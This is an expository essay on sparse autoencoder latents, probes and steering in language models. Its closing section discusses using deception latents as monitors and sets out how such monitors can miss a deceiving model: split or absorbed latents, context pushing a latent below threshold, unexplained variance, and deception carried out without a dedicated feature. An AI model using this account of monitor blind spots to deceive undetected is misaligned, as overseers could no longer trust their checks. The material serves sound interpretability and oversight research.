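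Suppose two concepts lie in the same direction but at different distances from the origin, at (1, 0) and (3, 0). In a TopK SAE whose encoder has no constant terms, tripling a vector triples every latent's value. The ranking stays the same, so the same latents fire for both concepts, but more strongly for the second. An SAE that gives each latent its own threshold could have a latent that fires only above 2. Its dictionary could then contain two latents with the same direction, one that fires for both concepts and one that fires only for the second. A map of that dictionary would show these latents as a very close pair, while the TopK dictionary could not represent them as separate detectors.

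TopK also fixes the number of active latents in advance. Suppose k is 2, and one concept varies along a line while another fills a four-dimensional subspace. The line needs only one latent, but the dictionary may split it between two that fire together. The subspace needs four active latents, so the dictionary may instead cover it with many latents that each fit a small region. A map would then show the line as a pair of latents and the subspace as a large cluster. An SAE with thresholds could use one latent for the line and four for the subspace.

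Training more TopK SAEs with new seeds would not reveal either problem, because they would all follow the same rule. PCA is an extreme case of this, since it gives the same axes every time on the same data, as long as no two axes have equal variance, yet those axes need not be the network's features. Similarly, SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths are more stable, which could mean that they recover the network's features more reliably or that their assumptions leave less room for alternatives.

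To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare different types of SAE as well as different seeds, and look for the same pattern without an SAE. The circle of months has passed more of these tests than most patterns, since it appears in dictionaries for several language models and in word embeddings, which involve no SAE. Few of the neighbourhoods and co-occurrence clusters found in single dictionaries have been checked in similar ways.

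## Detecting and steering a concept with one feature or with a group

A latent that appears in only one dictionary can still be useful if it activates when the concept in its label is present and if changing its strength changes the network's behaviour predictably. Single latents sometimes meet both conditions. Where they don't, researchers have tried groups of latents and directions learned from labelled examples.

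### The case for single latents

The best-known success is the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations by how well the text fitted the label. Text with strong activations fitted closely, while weak activations also occurred on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. When they clamped the latent, holding it at a high value while the model ran, the model's answers turned to the bridge. They had picked this latent partly because its meaning was straightforward, so the example shows what a single latent can do but not how a typical one behaves.

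Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran a much broader test on latents that respond to a single word and its variants, so the correct labels are hard to dispute. The researchers removed each latent's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in the word's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. For comparison, they removed random latents of similar strength from the same SAE. Removing the single-word latents lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE.

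The direction of the effect is reliable, but its size is usually small. For ordinary nouns, which made up about half of these latents, the word's score fell by an average of 0.06. If the other scores stay the same, that lowers the word's odds by about 6%. For numbers, the average fall was 0.52, which lowers the odds by about 41%. Single-word latents are also rare. Under a strict definition, GPT-2 small had 364 of them among about 295,000 latents, and 91% of the 364 were in the first layer.

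How much a word seems to depend on its latent also varies with the SAE. Cho and colleagues read the model's ranking of possible words directly from the edited layer and checked whether the word stayed within twice its earlier rank. In Gemma-3-1B, it did for 91% of latents from Google's GemmaScope SAEs but only 68% of latents from BatchTopK SAEs. For the LlamaScope SAEs, the figure was 96–98%, which suggests that other latents carry the same information. Those SAEs belong to different models, so their higher figure may come partly from the models themselves.

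### How many latents a concept takes

To count the latents that represent a concept, researchers need to know which texts contain it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar that controlled four properties: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and compared several types of SAE.

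Most latents helped to predict only one of the four properties, but each property was spread over many latents. As the researchers added latents to a probe's input, its accuracy usually stopped improving at about ten. A latent can therefore have a clear meaning and still miss much of the concept it appears to represent.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, report a far higher count. They trained GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people and asked it questions about six relations, such as birth city, employer and university. For each relation c, they calculated every latent's share B of the total average activation and then the effective number of latents,

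EffFeat(c) = exp(−Σₖ B(c,k) log B(c,k))

where k runs over the latents. The sum is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly the activation is spread. If n latents have equal shares, the result is n. If one latent has half the activation and two others have a quarter each, it is 2.8. For an ordinary SAE, the result ranged from hundreds to thousands per relation.

This formula can overcount badly because it includes every latent that is active while the model reads the question, even those that have nothing to do with the relation. Suppose a single latent fires at strength 1 on every question about birth cities and never elsewhere. Each question also activates nine other latents at strength 1, drawn evenly from a pool of 900 that respond to names and other details. Across all these questions, the birth-city latent has 10% of the total activation and each of the 900 others has 0.1%.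 The formula gives an effective number of about 630, although one latent identifies the relation perfectly.

Yang and colleagues then continued training the SAE with labelled examples, reserving one latent, or slot, for each relation. The effective number fell to about 1, but this may not be comparable with the hundreds or thousands for the ordinary SAE. The printed formula adds up only the six reserved slots, so its value cannot exceed 6. The larger figures must come from a sum over many more latents.

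The estimate of ten is more relevant to detecting a concept, because it counts the latents that improve a prediction. But it comes from simple generated sentences about four properties.

### Matching a concept with a group

A researcher who wants to use a group has to choose its members. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for image models, using photographs of birds with 312 labelled attributes and photographs of everyday scenes with 80 labelled types of object. They scored each match by its F1, which combines precision (the share of firings where the concept is present) with recall (the share of the concept's images on which the latent fires):

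F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One-to-one matching picks the latent with the highest F1 for the concept. Many-to-one matching starts with the latent that best fits the concept, sets aside the images it covers, and looks for the latent that best fits the remaining images. It repeats this until adding another latent no longer improves the group's F1. The group counts as active if any of its latents fires.

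For example, suppose 100 images show a striped breast. One latent fires on 50 of them and nowhere else, for an F1 of 0.67. A second fires on 40 of the other 50 and on 10 images without a striped breast, for an F1 of 0.53. Together they find 90 of the 100 images with 10 false alarms, so the group has an F1 of 0.90.

Groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than the best single latent in all four types of SAE that Klotz and colleagues tested. In one test that allowed up to 20 latents, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. The choice of latents matters a great deal. For one SAE trained on the everyday scenes, groups of up to ten latents chosen by their method improved F1 over an untrained SAE by 0.34 with 256 latents and by 0.40 with 2,048. Taking the ten latents with the best individual scores improved it by only 0.08 and 0.16.

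A rule that activates the group when any member fires suits a concept that the dictionary has split into separate cases, but not one it has split into parts. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, with one latent for stripes and another for the belly. Their rule would activate this group for every belly and every striped object. Detecting the combination requires both latents to fire, so the low scores for some attributes may reflect the rule as well as the SAE.

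A good match with the labels also doesn't show that the group responds to the concept itself. One latent matched to "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis pictures, one of which had no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues tested for such errors by using an image generator to change a single attribute of a picture, such as turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one, or to remove an object. They then checked whether the group for the added or removed concept switched on or off as it should.

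Larger dictionaries often did worse on this test even as their F1 improved. With one type of SAE trained on birds, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. A larger dictionary has more latents, and some of them may match the labels because they respond to a background or activity that is correlated with the concept.

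Groups for attributes that the edit did not change also switched on or off in 12% of cases for everyday scenes and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, though the rate for birds is about one in five. Some of these changes may come from imperfect edits, since a manual check suggests that around 10% of the bird pairs that passed the automatic filter were faulty.

### Side effects of steering

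If each latent stands for one concept, strengthening it should change only that concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by taking the latent that correlated most with each concept and setting it to five times its maximum strength. A probe at the last layer then measured how far the edit had moved the model's representation of every concept. They define a latent's selectivity as

selectivity = |change in the target| / Σ |change in each other concept|

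where the sum leaves out other values of the same property, such as news when the target is science.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and SAEs. The intended concept moved in the right direction, but the side effects together were typically larger. Because the score adds the side effects together, it makes them look worse than they are individually. For a domain such as science, the sum has seven terms: two voices, two tenses and three sentiments. If the target moves by 1, each of the others moves by an average of 0.57 at a selectivity of 0.25, or 0.17 at a selectivity of 0.84. These side effects are surprising because the same latents had looked selective when the researchers only observed their activations.

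When Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. This means the side effects don't come from interference between latents, so a single latent's direction must affect several concepts in the later layers by itself.

This additivity suggests that a group could steer more selectively than any of its members. Suppose one latent raises science by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, while another raises positive sentiment by 2 and doesn't affect science. Adding the first direction and subtracting half of the second would raise science by 2 without changing sentiment, but only if the effects also add up when a direction is subtracted. The combination is itself a single direction, although no latent in the dictionary points along it.

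The best latent for detecting a concept may also be a poor one for steering it. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work by Arad and others in which the latents that detect a concept in the input hardly overlapped with those that control it in the output. Yang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by measuring how well the same supervised slots in *AlignSAE* both detected and steered concepts.

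To test steering, they added the direction of a different relation's slot while GPT-2 answered a question. For example, when they strengthened the university slot, GPT-2 answered a question about a person's birth date with "Wesleyan University". A swap counted as successful only if the model named the correct fact about that person. The table shows the results when the researchers left out parts of the training.

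| Training of the slots | Correct slot most active, on new wordings | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91% | 85% |
| Without the penalty on correlation with other latents | 69% | 5% |
| Without the requirement that slots predict the answer | 17% | 72% |
| Without the labels that tie slots to relations | 17% | 5% |

Guessing would pick the correct slot 17% of the time. The second version could detect relations fairly well but hardly steer them, while the third could steer them but not detect them. The third needed a steering strength of 100 rather than 2, so its success doesn't show that it steered cleanly. Steering too strongly can also make a good slot less effective. With complete training, raising the strength from 2 to 10 reduced successful swaps from 85% to 23%.

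Supervision can therefore let one latent replace a group of latents, at least for six relations in GPT-2. Yang and colleagues caution that the neat correspondence between slots and relations comes from their training and need not reflect how the model itself organises the relations.

### The set of active latents

A researcher could treat all the latents active on a word as a description of its meaning, instead of choosing a group for each concept. If latents worked like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" would activate the latents for "shovel" along with some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, first confirmed that SAEs can behave this way. In artificial data with known features, large enough dictionaries represented a combination of two features with roughly the union of the latents for each.

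Language models behaved differently. Bolik and colleagues built 200 series of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and recorded which latents fired on the noun each time. If S₀ is the set for the noun alone and Sₖ the set after k adjectives, the share of lost latents is

|S₀ \ Sₖ| / |S₀|

where S₀ \ Sₖ contains the latents in the first set that are missing from the second. If 50 latents fire on "shovel" and 35 of them still fire on the same word in "yellow shovel", the loss is 30%. The actual losses were typically between 20% and 60%, and grew as the researchers added adjectives. A yellow shovel is no less a shovel, so the set changes far more than the meaning.

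Absorption could explain some losses, but the pattern was much the same in Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption. In the middle layers, up to about 60% of the latents lost after one adjective had been active at an earlier layer. At the point of loss, about 80% of these had an input on the noun that was close to zero rather than strongly negative, so they had dropped below their threshold without being actively suppressed.

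Recording each latent as on or off makes such changes look larger, because a latent that barely fires counts as much as one that fires strongly. The share of total activation that disappears would be a fairer measure. Counting the latents that change when the added word carries almost no meaning would also help, since any extra word changes the noun's context and position.

The sets of active latents do carry some information about meaning. When Bolik and colleagues compared passages of ordinary text by how many active latents they shared, the closest passages often had a common topic, such as political summits and conferences. For single words, they measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity and compared the results with human categories. In Gemma 3 270M, the sets recovered these categories no better than the cosine similarity between the original activation vectors. They also barely predicted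 which members of a category people find most typical, such as a robin rather than a penguin for birds. Activation vectors also do poorly at that task, so this failure isn't specific to latents.

### One direction or one latent

Someone who already knows which concept to look for can train a linear probe on labelled examples. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, probes identified the concepts considerably better than the best single latent for each, and in the bird photographs they also did much better than groups of latents. Mueller and colleagues report that other evaluations, including the 2025 benchmark AxBench, also suggest that SAEs are generally worse than simple supervised methods. One such method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it.

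A probe reads along a single direction w, so its success may seem to contradict the finding that a concept takes many latents. But an SAE approximates the activation vector x as a constant plus the sum of the latents' contributions hⱼdⱼ, so

w·x ≈ constant + Σⱼ hⱼ(w·dⱼ).

The probe therefore acts like a weighted group that includes every latent. Suppose a dictionary has split a concept into three latents that each fire at strength 1 on a different third of its occurrences. If w has a dot product of 1 with each latent's direction, the probe outputs 1 on every occurrence, while any single latent misses two-thirds of them. The probe can also use information that the SAE did not reconstruct.

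So the network may represent a concept along one direction even when no single latent captures it. Mueller and colleagues found that each of their probes was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others, so a suitable direction did exist for these simple properties. The dictionary divides the concept among ten latents, but this doesn't show that the network has ten features for it.

A probe can learn anything that distinguishes its training examples, including a property that merely tends to accompany the concept. When Mueller and colleagues made two concepts almost perfectly correlated in the training data, the probes lost their advantage. SAEs trained on the differences between pairs of activation vectors were less affected by the correlation.

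An accurate probe may also steer badly. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-2 two-step questions, such as who the classmate of a person's mentor is. A probe identified the relations with nearly 100% accuracy, but pushing the model along the probe's directions changed the answers less often than steering with the supervised slots did. As with the emotion vectors, researchers have to choose a probe's concept in advance.

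### The strong feature hypothesis

The success of probes supports the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong version (that all features are directions) with the claims that a network's whole computation consists of operations on features and that each feature has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If all of this were true, a large enough dictionary of features would completely describe the network. Researchers could then assess a model's safety by going through the dictionary, a strategy that Elhage and colleagues raised in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

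One objection is that a "single meaning" is hard to define. For example, "greyhound" could count as a separate concept or as a variety of "dog". Some variables also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output. A network could use a direction to represent such a variable, and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it might never work out what it does.

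A deeper objection is that a network can contain knowledge without having a feature for it. A chess program might always move its knights legally without storing the rule for knights anywhere, because many small computations together produce legal moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. On this view, a feature is sometimes only a by-product of computation, and some computations produce no feature.

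Finding a feature doesn't show how the network computes it. A latent for Arabic text might respond only to the alphabet or also to grammar. The network would compute the feature differently in each case, but the label would be the same.

The experiments with latents don't settle this dispute. When a concept is spread over ten latents, a defender of the hypothesis can blame the dictionary, and the probes partly support this reply. The side effects of steering are harder to explain away because they suggest that a direction can do more in the network than its label describes, though a better direction might have fewer side effects. Tacit knowledge is the hardest case to test, since a failure to find a feature could also mean that the search was inadequate.

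### What a silent deception latent means

These problems matter most when someone uses a latent to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against inferring too much from the fact that such latents exist. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are three different things, so a deception latent might fire because the model is processing a novel about a con artist.

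It is an even more serious mistake to conclude from a silent latent that the model is being honest. The latent can stay silent during deception for several reasons:

- The dictionary may have divided deception among several latents, through splitting or absorption, and the monitor may be watching the wrong one.
- The context may have pushed the latent just below its threshold, as adjectives do to latents for nouns.
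- The information may lie outside the dictionary. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, which could leave up to 35% unexplained, and they covered only the middle layer.
- The model may deceive without representing deception as such, in the way that a chess program can follow a rule it doesn't store.

A latent's failure to fire is still some evidence against deception, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the latent fires when deception does occur. Suppose a model is deceptive in 10% of conversations, and the latent fires in 60% of those and in 5% of the honest ones. If the latent doesn't fire, the probability of deception falls from 10% to 4.5%. If the latent fired in 95% of deceptive conversations, the probability would fall to 0.6%. Templeton and colleagues could check whether the text fitted the label when a latent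 fired, but found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on text that fits its label.

Watching a group of latents would catch more cases of deception but also produce more false alarms. If five latents each fire independently in 2% of honest conversations, at least one will fire in almost 10% of them. A probe could learn how much weight to give each latent, but training it requires examples of deception. If those examples are mostly staged lies, the probe may learn to detect the staging and miss deception that serves the model's own goals.

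A monitor that uses a direction in the model's activations to detect deception needs testing on conversations where researchers know by other means whether the model was deceptive. They can also remove that direction and run the same conversations again. If the deception continues, the model doesn't need the direction to deceive and could deceive without triggering the monitor.
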